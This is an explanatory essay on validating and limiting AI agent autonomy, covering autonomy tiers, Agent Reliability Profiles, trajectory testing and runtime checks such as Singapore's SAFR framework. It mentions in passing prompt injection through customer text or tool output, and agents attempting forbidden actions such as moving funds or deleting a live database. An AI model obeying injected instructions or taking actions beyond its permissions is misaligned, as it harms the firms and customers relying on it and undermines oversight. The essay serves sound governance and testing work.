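# Validating the autonomy of AI agents and limiting it to what testing can establish

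## What agent autonomy is and what it means to validate it

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that can change things outside itself. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. The same language model, connected to the shop's order database and payment account, can settle a complaint by sending the customer money. Companies already run agents that write code and draft credit assessments, and someone has to decide how much each agent may do before a person approves it. Validation informs that decision by gathering evidence that the system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it.

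A customer-refund agent is a useful example because it is small and its mistakes cost money. Suppose a retailer gives a language model tools to read orders, draft replies and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, decides whether the claim qualifies, issues the refund and replies to the customer.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

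The agent's capability is what it can do, such as finding the right order, applying the policy correctly and entering the right amount. Its permission is what the retailer allows it to do. The retailer can set this without changing the model, for example by issuing a payment key that rejects any refund above $50. An instruction to stay under $50 is a much weaker limit, since nothing stops the payment if the model doesn't follow it. Autonomy is what the agent does without a person deciding. If a support worker must approve each refund, the agent has little autonomy, no matter how good its judgement or how high its limit.

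Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the setting in which it works. They also distinguish it from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The payments company Stripe limits the autonomy of capable agents by having humans review their work. It merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review, as Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*.

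The separation is less clear in practice than in design. A support worker who faces 400 approval requests a day may approve all of them without checking, and the agent is then making the decisions, regardless of what its designers intended.

### Levels, fallback and operating conditions

The best-known scale of automation is J3016, a standard for cars published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), defines levels from 0, with no driving automation, to 5, where the system can drive under all conditions in which people can. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both, while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system drives by itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level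 4 system also drives by itself only under defined conditions, but it can keep the risk down without anyone taking over.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". The drafters of its 2021 edition objected that people apply the word to every level of driving automation, and that even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands. Writers on AI agents still use the word, usually in a sense close to the narrower one that Feng and colleagues give it.

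Level 3 and Level 4 differ in the fallback, SAE's term for the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or the car reaches a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that performs one well may not perform the other well. A car that can pull onto the shoulder by itself only when the shoulder is free is still Level 3, because it cannot do so every time.

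Those conditions (road type, weather, speed, time of day and place) make up the operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain matters at least as much as the level. A Level 4 system for a simple, closed site is easier to build than a Level 3 system for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather, which is one reason not to read the level numbers as a ranking.

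Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft on financial services, adapted the scheme to software agents. They define each tier by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue. Applied to refunds, their tiers look like this:

| Tier | What the refund agent does | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Suggests an answer; a worker handles the claim | Nobody needs to: the worker is already in charge |
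| T1 | Performs one step, such as drafting a reply, when a worker asks | The worker, continuously |
| T2 | Works through the claim but pauses before each refund, showing the order and the amount | The worker, continuously |
| T3 | Settles claims and passes on those that are uncertain or hit a defined trigger, such as a fraud warning | The worker, after a handoff |
| T4 | Settles claims within fixed limits without approval; software blocks anything outside them | The system, which falls into a tested safe state as far as possible and notifies a person afterwards |

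Hsu and colleagues attribute the risk at T3 to the handoff. A worker who receives a half-finished claim has to work out what the agent has already promised and paid while an impatient customer waits.

The refund agent's domain might cover orders from the retailer's own website, within 30 days of delivery, for goods under $50, from customers who write in English and whose accounts have no fraud warning. By SAE's logic, the agent is inside its domain only while all these conditions hold. A $30 claim from an account with a fraud warning is outside the domain, and either the agent or the software around it has to detect that.

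The analogy with cars is imperfect because stopping on a road is often reasonably safe, while an agent that stops partway through a task can cause harm. If a refund agent stops after sending the payment but before updating the order record, the customer can claim the refund twice. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each task and test it. They also have to plan for the model itself failing and being unable to hand over the task. For cars, SAE provides for this with a separate mechanism that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop. What counts as a safe state is not fully settled for cars either, and a commentator at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the minimal risk condition into an "attainable" one, which the driving system can reach given its constraints, and an "expected" one.

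A more serious limit is that, according to SAE, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level to express design intent. The user of a Level 3 car therefore remains the designated fallback even after falling asleep, which is sensible in a vocabulary but would be hopeless as a safety argument. Hsu and colleagues are stricter about agents and reject a claim about the autonomy tier if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. Their rule seems better for validation, since the worker with 400 requests a day, like the sleeping driver, is assigned to oversee the system but isn't paying attention.

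Car regulators look beyond a system's automation level for evidence that it is safe. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, manufacturers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems in China will have to run simulations, closed-track tests and road tests under rules that take effect in July 2027. The scheme also includes confirmatory testing and a review of the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

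### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that a system matches its written specification. For the refund agent, this includes checking that the payment tool rejects a refund of $50.01, that the log records every payment, and that a fraud warning triggers a handoff. Validation is broader and means checking that the system does what people need from it in real use. Customers with broken kettles should get their money, people who type "arrived broken" just to get a refund should not, and support staff should be able to follow what happened. An agent can pass every verification check and still fail validation, because the specification may leave out something that matters.

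Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a system meets a stated standard. A certificate is only as informative as the standard and the tests behind it. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates", from which other developers and other agents could learn how an agent behaves. Such a certificate could establish that the refund agent consults a worker before paying, but not that it pays the right people.

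The field does not use "validated" and "verified" consistently. Hsu and colleagues distinguish them by who did the testing. They call a deployment "Validated" when the institution has tested it in its own environment and "Verified" when a qualified independent assessor has run the same tests. Anyone comparing claims about agents has to check which sense is meant.

### Why ordinary software testing fits agents poorly

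A conventional software test supplies an input and compares the output with the right answer. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that for an agent the thing to judge is the trajectory, the whole ordered run of situations and actions, which they write as

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

Here s_t is the state at step t (the order record, the conversation so far and whatever the agent holds in memory). The action a_t may be a lookup, a message, a refund, a handoff or a decision to stop. The annotations m_t, such as timestamps and tool names, let someone reconstruct the step. Two runs can end in the same correct refund even if the agent read another customer's records in one of them. A test of the final answer would score both runs equally. Mirto and colleagues identify five ways in which such systems don't fit the assumptions of simple component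 testing.

The determinacy mismatch arises because a classical test should give the same result each time, but an agent can act differently on the same input. If the refund agent receives the broken-kettle message twenty times, it may check the delivery record first in some runs, ask for a photograph in others, and once offer a replacement. The tester has to decide which variation is acceptable. The agent can probably vary the order of its lookups, but not the refund amount. One successful run shows that the agent can succeed, but estimating how often it will succeed requires a larger sample.

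Decomposition is the assumption that evidence about the parts, with some integration tests, supports a claim about the whole. This assumption can fail even when the retailer's order lookup, policy search and payment tool each work in isolation. If a payment goes through but its confirmation arrives late, the agent may treat the payment as failed and pay again. Each component would still pass its own tests, and only a test that runs the full sequence with the delay would expose the fault.

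The specification mismatch is perhaps the hardest to remove through engineering. Instructions like "be fair to the customer" and "escalate when appropriate" are harder to turn into tests than "refund up to $50", because the right action depends on context and on what has already happened in the conversation. Mirto and colleagues recommend explicit contracts about the limits of the agent's autonomy, constraints that software enforces while the agent runs, and evidence from scenarios. The retailer can write down that any mention of injury goes to a person, and can assemble difficult cases for experienced staff to judge, but these rules and cases won't capture everything it means by "fair".

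The next difficulty is that test environments are simpler than live use. Sample orders are tidy and don't change, and simulated customers tell the truth, whereas in live use the courier's tracking data lags by a day, customers argue, and some of them lie. A customer can also paste in text that looks like an instruction from the retailer, hoping the model will follow it. Mirto and colleagues discuss a similar attack, indirect prompt injection, in which malicious content reaches the agent through the output of its tools. They call for simulation, adversarial scenarios and monitoring in live use, since a fixed set of mock orders will contain none of these problems.

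Finally, an agent that is correct at first can become wrong later, but conventional practice treats correctness as something a team establishes before release. The refund agent may pass its tests in March and be wrong in June because the retailer changed its returns window, the vendor updated the model, or the agent began applying old exceptions stored in its memory as rules. Researchers have studied this problem the least. It is the main subject of 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified.

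A software engineer could fairly object that this comparison caricatures classical testing. Good testers have never assumed that working parts guarantee a working whole, and engineers of physical control systems have long tested behaviour over time and in a closed loop with the environment. Mirto and colleagues accept much of this. They say their comparison is with simplified, component-focused testing, and they keep the classical methods where they suit: deterministic subsystems, the code that wraps each tool, validators, interfaces and change control. The refund cap, for example, should have an ordinary unit test. They also acknowledge that evidence about whole trajectories from deployed agents remains scarce. The five mismatches therefore support the view that component tests are insufficient better than they support any estimate of how often the mismatches cause agents to fail.

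### Why the thing to validate is a deployment

If failures come from the combination of model, tools and setting, then testing the model alone cannot show whether the refund agent is fit to act. Hsu and colleagues use the deployment as their unit, meaning one particular configuration in one organisation. A deployment's identity includes the model and version, the surrounding software and its policy settings, the list of tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the period when the configuration was in force. Where several agents work together, it also includes who may delegate what to whom and how credentials pass between them.

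Two retailers might buy the same refund agent. One runs it in a test environment with read-only access, where its worst error is a bad draft, while the other gives it a live payment key. The vendor's evaluation is the same for both, but it cannot measure what either retailer could lose, because that depends on how each one configured the agent. Configuration changes within a single firm can matter just as much. Raising the refund cap from $50 to $500 leaves the model's parameters unchanged but gives fraudsters a reason to probe an agent they had ignored.

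If every configuration needs its own evidence, a firm with hundreds of agents has to run hundreds of validations, many of them nearly the same. Hsu and colleagues would let firms reuse vendor assessments and shared catalogues of capabilities as inputs. This is reasonable because how easily customers can talk a model out of a policy depends partly on the model, and someone can measure that once for many buyers. They still require a separate judgement for each combination, because the setting and the way capabilities work together can change both what the agent can do and how it might fail. How much of the evidence carries over from one deployment to the next is an empirical question, and the answer largely determines whether validation at this level is practical.

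People who accept the deployment as the unit still disagree about how much freedom an agent should have. Hsu and colleagues want the deploying institution to state a bounded claim about the agent in an Agent Reliability Profile, and to rely on the agent only as far as tests support that claim. Others rely on software that checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Some would start the agent under close supervision and extend its autonomy as its record in use grows. Feng and colleagues note that some researchers argue against developing fully autonomous agents at all. Many organisations would rather use the governance they already have, because they think existing risk controls, professional duties and product law can cover agents without a separate regime.

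## First view: limit autonomy to a claim that has been tested

A vendor that calls its refund agent reliable has told the retailer very little, because the agent may do well when a worker approves every payment but badly when nobody does. It may also handle refunds on $30 kettles correctly but be easy to fool over a $900 laptop. Those who would tie autonomy to tested claims argue that nobody can say whether an agent is reliable without specifying how much it does alone, where it operates, what actions it can take and what safeguards are in place. Once these are specified, a tester knows which tests to run and what would count as a failure.

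They argue that test results support conclusions about conditions like those of the test, and that this support weakens as conditions diverge. A retailer that tests its agent on small kitchen goods and then lets it refund laptops can no longer rely on its old results. It can either test again or keep the agent to kitchen goods. A stated limit also lets an insurer or a business partner see what nobody has tested.

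Hsu and colleagues have developed this view in the most detail. They propose the Agent Reliability Profile, a standard record for a single agent deployment. They designed it for financial services, with sponsorship from MLCommons, a non-profit, and think it could work in other fields if experts there rewrote the parts that describe the setting.

### The four parts of the claim

For a deployment D, they write the scope of the claim as

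S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier and O is the operational design domain. A⁺ and A⁻ are the sets of permitted and prohibited kinds of action, which together make up one part of the claim. C is the control envelope, the safeguards around the agent. For the refund agent, T might be T3, since the agent settles refund claims and hands doubtful ones to a worker. O would be small, recent website orders. A⁺ would include reading orders and paying refunds, A⁻ would include changing anyone's access rights, and C would include the payment key that rejects anything above $50.

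It must be possible to disprove each part of the claim. The claim about the domain fails if the agent pays out on a request from an account with a fraud warning. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials would let it change who can approve refunds, even if it has never done so. The claim about safeguards fails if the $50 cap appears in the policy document but not on the live payment key. The claim about the tier fails if doubtful cases go through without a handoff.

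Besides the tiers T0 to T4, the status U, for "unprofiled", applies when an organisation has not specified the safeguards, the fallback or the limits on action, so no claim about reliability is available. The organisation must then fix the gaps, suspend the agent's work or document that it accepts a high risk. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that relies on an inattentive worker. They therefore record six other features alongside the tier, including the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected and whether the set of tools is fixed in advance.

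The domain is the least standardised part. The draft's list of candidate uses in finance has 52 entries, from complaint handling to margin calls (demands that an investor put up more collateral), and is expected to grow. An agent also has to recognise when a request falls outside its domain, and then halt, refuse or pass the matter on. A market-research agent, for example, should refuse an instruction to help with a margin call. The agent therefore has to be tested as well as the description of its domain, because even a precise description is of little use if the agent cannot tell when a request falls outside it.

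Actions differ greatly in how hard they are to undo, and the twelve action classes follow that difference. Applied to the retailer, they look like this:

| Class | Example for a retailer | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Look up an order | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Compare a claim with the returns policy | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a reply for a worker to send | Fully |
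| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest that a worker approve the claim | Fully |
| A5 Write to internal records | Add a note to the order | Yes |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close the claim | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Email the customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Place a temporary hold on an account | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Pay the refund | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | No, and it has legal effect |
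| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter who may approve refunds | No, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Start a second agent to deal with the courier | It multiplies what the system can do |

On this axis alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But the classes are so coarse that a $30 refund falls into the same one as the release of a large wire payment, and only the domain and the payment cap separate them. Reading counts as harmless in the table because the draft excludes data theft and leaks, which is a large omission for an agent with access to customer records. Agents can also move funds together when none of them could do so alone, for example if one retrieves an order, another fills in a payment and a third submits it. The profile therefore has to record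 the combined action, and testing has to cover the whole chain.

The control envelope comes from a catalogue of 55 safeguards. Some, such as a requirement to cite evidence or refuse, act on the model, and others, such as spending caps, act on its tools. The catalogue also includes approval gates, logs, isolated test environments and limits on what agents may delegate to one another. Hsu and colleagues don't say which safeguards an agent needs, so an organisation can produce an accurate profile of a badly contained agent. Its risk committee or regulator then has to decide whether the containment is good enough.

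### Floors, levels of assurance and expiry

The issued profile adds evidence and conditions to the scope:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence. F is the set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that no average can offset. V states how long the claim holds and what ends it. I identifies the issuer, the deployment and the method, and includes the signatures.

One of the draft's worked examples is a coding agent that writes software changes and submits them for human approval. To meet its floors, the agent must not attempt any catastrophic action during the test run or have a tool failure from which the system cannot recover. It must also detect the edge of its domain at a rate above a mandatory threshold. An agent that completed 98% of its tasks but once tried to delete a live database would get no profile. An organisation should set these floors before testing, since it could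 otherwise choose them to fit the results.

The evidence record shows what supports each entry in the profile: a measurement, a check against the running configuration, a signed document, a named owner's assurance, or no evidence at all. Suppose a bank's policy gives an agent read-only access, but the agent's credential also allows writing. A profile compiled from documents and settings records this conflict, and a tested profile establishes what the agent can actually change.

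The three levels of assurance correspond to who has tested the agent. At Level 1, "Asserted", the organisation compiles a profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. Level 2 is "Validated" (the organisation's own tests) and Level 3 "Verified" (an independent assessor's). Each of the four parts of the claim can have its own level, and the headline level is the lowest:

L_headline(P) = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

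Suppose an outside assessor has verified an agent's permissions and safeguards, the bank has tested the domain itself, and the autonomy tier rests only on documents. The levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the headline is Level 1. If the headline were an average, the two outside verifications would raise it and could hide the fact that nobody had checked how much the agent does alone. The minimum rule prevents this, but a bank gets no credit in the headline for improving anything except its weakest part.

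To compare an agent with those of other institutions, an assessor can run it in a shared environment on hidden, changing scenarios and mark its profile as "Benchmarked". The result doesn't raise the agent's assurance level, because the shared environment differs from the one in which the agent works.

A profile expires after a fixed period, which is one month for the coding agent, or sooner if there is a material change. Changes that usually void a profile include a new domain, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and any change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. Hsu and colleagues also suggest a stricter arrangement, in which a profile would lapse automatically after a set number of days unless the organisation reasserted it or validated it again with new information.

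### A payment-exceptions agent, from claim to suspension

The draft follows one agent through this process. A vendor sells the agent to handle payment exceptions, which are payments that a bank cannot process normally, perhaps because the account details don't match, and that staff have to investigate and repair. The vendor's evaluation shows that the agent handles multi-step reconciliation reliably. The bank then decides that the agent must not move funds autonomously and that a person must approve anything that goes to a customer.

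The resulting claim places the agent at T2 for payment exceptions, where a person approves every material action. The agent may read, analyse, draft and write to internal records (A1, A2, A3 and A5), but it may not move funds (A9) or communicate externally (A7). The bank itself has tested the claim, at Level 2. The profile is stricter on customer messages than the bank's own policy, which would let the agent send them with approval. Under the profile, the agent can draft a message, but a member of staff has to send it.

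The example puts several other classes of action, such as closing a case, on neither the permitted nor the prohibited list. Any class the bank has not permitted is still forbidden, because by the paper's test a claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow any class outside the permitted set. The prohibited list is still useful because testers can use it to decide which attempts to provoke.

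Once the agent is running, its credential refers to the profile, so the payments platform can confirm which deployment is calling and what the bank has cleared it to do. If the agent tries to move funds, software blocks the call and logs the attempt. The blocked attempt shows that the safeguard works, but also that the agent proposes actions it was never entitled to take, and someone should find out why. In the coding agent's test, the agent fails a minimum requirement if it attempts a catastrophic action, even if the attempt has no effect.

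Then the vendor ships a new version of the model. The profile lists this kind of change as one that voids it, so the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day. This is the best argument for the scheme, because without a profile the bank might have treated the update as routine maintenance and gone on relying on results from a model it no longer used.

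The example leaves open whether the bank would learn of the change and what the agent would do while its profile was suspended. A list of changes that void a profile is useful only if somebody detects them, and a bank that rents a model from a vendor may depend on the vendor to announce an update. Suspending the profile withdraws the claim and returns the decision to the committee, but it doesn't stop the agent. If an agent without a profile can keep working under a documented acceptance of high risk, a committee facing a backlog of payments could presumably accept the same risk for an agent whose profile is suspended. The view limits autonomy only where the organisation requires a valid profile to run the agent, ideally with software enforcing the requirement.

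### Measuring how much an agent does alone

Feng and colleagues approach the same problem from the user's side, with five levels that correspond to five user roles. As an operator, a support worker handles the claim and calls on the agent for help. As a collaborator, the worker shares the tasks with the agent and can take over its part at any time. As a consultant, the worker gives advice while the agent plans and carries out the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

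These levels don't correspond exactly to the tiers. Hsu and colleagues require a T4 agent to have a tested safe state and software that blocks anything outside its limits. An agent that a person only observes can qualify for the highest of the five levels without either. If its owner had never specified a fallback, the profile scheme would give it the status U instead of a tier.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. To get one, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument modeled on the safety case, with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body runs its own private evaluations and either issues the certificate or asks the developer to revise the agent or the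 argument. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, although renewal could be quicker after a minor change. Unlike the profile, the certificate has no self-assessed version.

They suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, a standby user gives it simple approvals, then advice, then more active help, until it succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. This procedure seems inconsistent with their separation of autonomy from capability, since the help an agent needs depends heavily on its capability. A poor refund agent that never consults anyone would receive a low autonomy level, because it would need a lot of help to reach the success rate. Understating autonomy is dangerous in a certificate that is supposed to state its upper limit.

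Another approach is to read the code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, without running them. Three researchers inspected the orchestration code, which passes inputs and outputs between the language model, its tools and the user. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes: what actions it can take, how far its environment constrains it, how its agents interact, when it consults a person, and how well a person can see what it is doing.

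Eight of the ten applications received the highest rating for actions, which means that they can execute code and so do almost anything that software can do. Seven received the highest rating for human involvement, which means that the agents never consult the user. The method requires few resources, can cover many agents quickly, and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during a test. It can also identify agents that appear to involve humans more than they do. For example, AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but the agent may continue after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. An agent that talks to the user may also be running several others that don't.

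The raters' agreement varied by attribute. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 across all attributes. It was highest for how agents interact (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), and lower for the environment (0.60), visibility (0.47) and actions (0.30). Cihon and colleagues attribute the low agreement on actions to developers who add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell from the code what an agent can do.

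That figure should worry supporters of the profile, because permitted and prohibited actions are central to it and the draft has twelve classes where these raters had three levels. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a bank can also inspect credentials, access rights and records of tool calls, which the raters of open-source code could not. But the scheme depends on two competent people describing the same agent in the same way, and in this small study they often did not when they had only the code. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. Code also can't show whether a worker reads requests before approving them.

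### Reversibility and release criteria in Singapore

Singapore has put similar ideas into official guidance. Its minister for digital development and information presented the framework at Davos in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes an agent's autonomy from what its tools allow, which it calls "action-space", much as Feng and colleagues do.

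IMDA advises organisations to assess risk by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The reversibility of the agent's actions and its access to sensitive data affect severity, while autonomy, task complexity and exposure to outside systems affect likelihood. IMDA also recommends testing agents before deployment, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards. It says some tasks would be better left to software that follows fixed rules, an option that is easy to forget once a firm has decided to deploy an agent and is only discussing its tier.

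One of its case studies is Dayos, a business-automation firm headquartered in Singapore that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

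Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. The case study gives no error rate, so it is stronger evidence that firms can set limits this way than that these limits are right. Setting them depends heavily on judgement. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible but doesn't let the agent change permissions, and the line between the two isn't obvious. Hsu and colleagues class altering permissions as irreversible. An administrator can withdraw access in a minute, but that doesn't undo what someone has already read.

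Researchers, AI developers and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026, and their work led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of these, "validated deployment", requires that the criteria for releasing an agent match its autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the scope of what it can do. The same criteria should govern updates and withdrawal. Developers build the tests, the deploying organisation decides which autonomy level to grant and when to expand or restrict it, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic conditions. This is essentially the profile's view without its detailed format. The principle comes with an admission that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life.

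### What remains unproven

The profile is still a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues report no pilots. They plan five phases. The first would test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words, which is the right place to start because the code raters disagreed. In later phases, institutions would compile Level 1 profiles, run Level 2 tests, settle who may act as an independent assessor and build a shared benchmark. To their credit, Hsu and colleagues also say when to stop, for example if Level 1 profiles prove expensive or don't help anyone make a decision.

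They would count the Level 2 phase as a success if it produced findings that surprised the institutions, such as permissions broader than policy allows. Such findings would be valuable even if the rest of the scheme failed, but they would not show that agents with good profiles cause fewer incidents. The paper lists that as a question for research. It also doesn't settle how many times a tester should repeat a scenario when an agent's behaviour varies. Until that is settled, "reliably" in the bounded claim has no fixed meaning, so two banks could each report a Level 2 profile for the same kind of agent, one after ten runs and the other after ten thousand.

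The profile depends most on research into validity over time, and there is little of it. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 14 deal mainly with this topic, compared with 105 on how agents behave. Anyone running a scheme that voids claims after material changes needs to know which changes matter and how quickly old results go out of date, and 14 papers provide limited evidence on either. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the study measured the amount of research, not its quality. Four-fifths of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the balance could shift soon. The search terms probably don't fully explain the shortage, since the query for the database that supplied about half the records specifically targeted work on drift, the gradual change of a system's behaviour.

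Another objection is that Levels 1 and 2 are self-assessed, and firms have reasons to classify their own agents favourably. To address this, the draft labels these levels as self-reported, requires a named owner to sign and treats claims without evidence as unprofiled. Labels help a careful reader, but a procurement team may see a signed profile in a standard format and look no further. Independent assessment is the obvious remedy, but the draft leaves assessors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for later. Many organisations would still learn something from an honest self-assessment, because a Level 1 profile can reveal an agent that nobody owns or a credential that allows more than the policy does.

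The amount of testing required may be the hardest problem. If every agent had the coding agent's one-month limit, a bank with 100 agents would need 1,200 validations a year, even if no vendor changed a model. Other organisations could need far more. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, and teams at Stripe continuously create and modify agents on a platform that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Nobody will test each of these agents by hand every month. An organisation under that pressure might skip retests, define its domains so broadly that few changes count as material, or delay useful updates, including security fixes, to keep its profiles valid.

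Hsu and colleagues reply with the Platform Baseline Profile, a shared profile for a platform that runs many agents. It sets upper limits for everything the platform hosts. No agent may exceed a stated tier without passing a defined check, software makes prohibited classes of action unavailable, and no session can reach data outside its authorised context. A single counterexample refutes the claim that these limits hold. To qualify, a platform also needs a closed register of tools, version control and a permanent record of each session's permissions. An independent assessor verifies the platform once, and the platform can generate Level 1 profiles for its agents largely automatically. The bank then retests only the riskier agents individually.

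This makes the scheme affordable by reducing what it establishes. The platform's profile covers containment but, as the authors say, not the quality of any agent's work. A refund agent hosted on the platform could stay within its ceiling, access only the data it should and still refuse half the valid claims. Its own profile would be at Level 1, meaning nobody has run the agent to produce it. For an agent that drafts internal summaries, containment may be all a bank needs. If an agent's permitted actions are consequential, the bank still needs the expensive tests, and it is unclear how many of its agents are in that group.

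The shared profile also concentrates risk. An overly broad credential template or a compromised entry in the tool catalogue can give every hosted agent the same fault. If the platform's claim fails, every profile that depends on it is void. A bank could find that none of its 400 agents has a valid profile, and it would be under great pressure to let them keep running. Under the draft's proposal, platforms would track which agents depend on which components, so that a change to one tool invalidates only the profiles that rely on it. This doesn't help when the fault is in a part of the platform that every agent uses. However, the agents would share that part with or without a profile, and 400 separate assessments that ignored it would also miss the fault. The draft leaves open how to test a platform's claim adversarially across so many agents.

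## Second view: check each action before it happens

Testing before launch supports a prediction about how an agent will behave. Advocates of runtime checks want to rely less on that prediction, so they have software inspect each action before it takes effect and block any that breaks a rule. The refund agent's $50 payment key is a simple example. The agent might attempt a $900 refund because it misread the returns policy, because a customer pasted in a fake instruction from the retailer, or because the vendor changed the model overnight. The payment fails in each case, whether or not the retailer foresaw the cause.

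With such a limit, the retailer also knows the most it could lose in a day. If the key allows at most 200 refunds a day, the agent can't pay out more than $10,000, however badly it goes wrong. Testing alone can't establish that maximum. A tester who sees no wrong refunds in 1,000 trials learns that they are probably rare, but not how much the next one could cost. The limit still holds after a model update, when test results from the old model may no longer apply.

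Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* argues that even a perfectly assessed model can take a forbidden action in live use, so assurance has to cover each action as well as the model. Speed is another reason to check actions before they happen, because an agent can complete a payment before anyone has time to read about it, and only software can reliably intervene that fast.

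### Singapore's framework for checking agents in finance

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework it developed with financial institutions and technology firms. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or settling insurance claims.

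Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. The agent identity component ties each proposed action to a registered agent. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, drawn from its own policies, regulation, product rules and users' instructions. The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and assigns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. The audit log records every decision. The system can only add to the log, and tampering leaves a trace. All four components work from a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

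Suppose a manufacturer's treasury agent proposes to pay a packaging supplier $18,000. (The manufacturer and its rules are invented, but the steps are SAFR's.) The envelope gives the payee, amount, account number, reason (an invoice due on Friday) and evidence (the invoice and the purchase order). The identity component first confirms that the request comes from the registered treasury agent. The disposition engine then retrieves the rules for supplier payments. The manufacturer lets this agent pay approved suppliers up to $25,000 if the invoice matches a purchase order, but it wants a person to look at any payment to an account whose details changed in the past 30 days.

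The supplier's account number changed yesterday. The amount and the invoice pass, but the account doesn't, so the engine escalates the payment. A treasury clerk phones the supplier on the number in the company's files, learns that nobody there has changed banks, and rejects the payment. The log now holds the proposed payment, the rules that applied and the outcome. Small changes to the facts would have led to other outcomes:

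| Outcome | What happens | When the $18,000 payment might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The payment goes through without a person | The invoice matches and the account is unchanged |
| Observe | The payment goes through, with a flag for monitoring | It is the supplier's third invoice this week |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | The account number changed yesterday |
| Deny | The payment is blocked | The supplier isn't on the approved list |

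An institution can build SAFR into the agent, so that the agent produces a governance record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway suits agents that already exist. It also seems safer, because the built-in version depends on the agent declaring every action.

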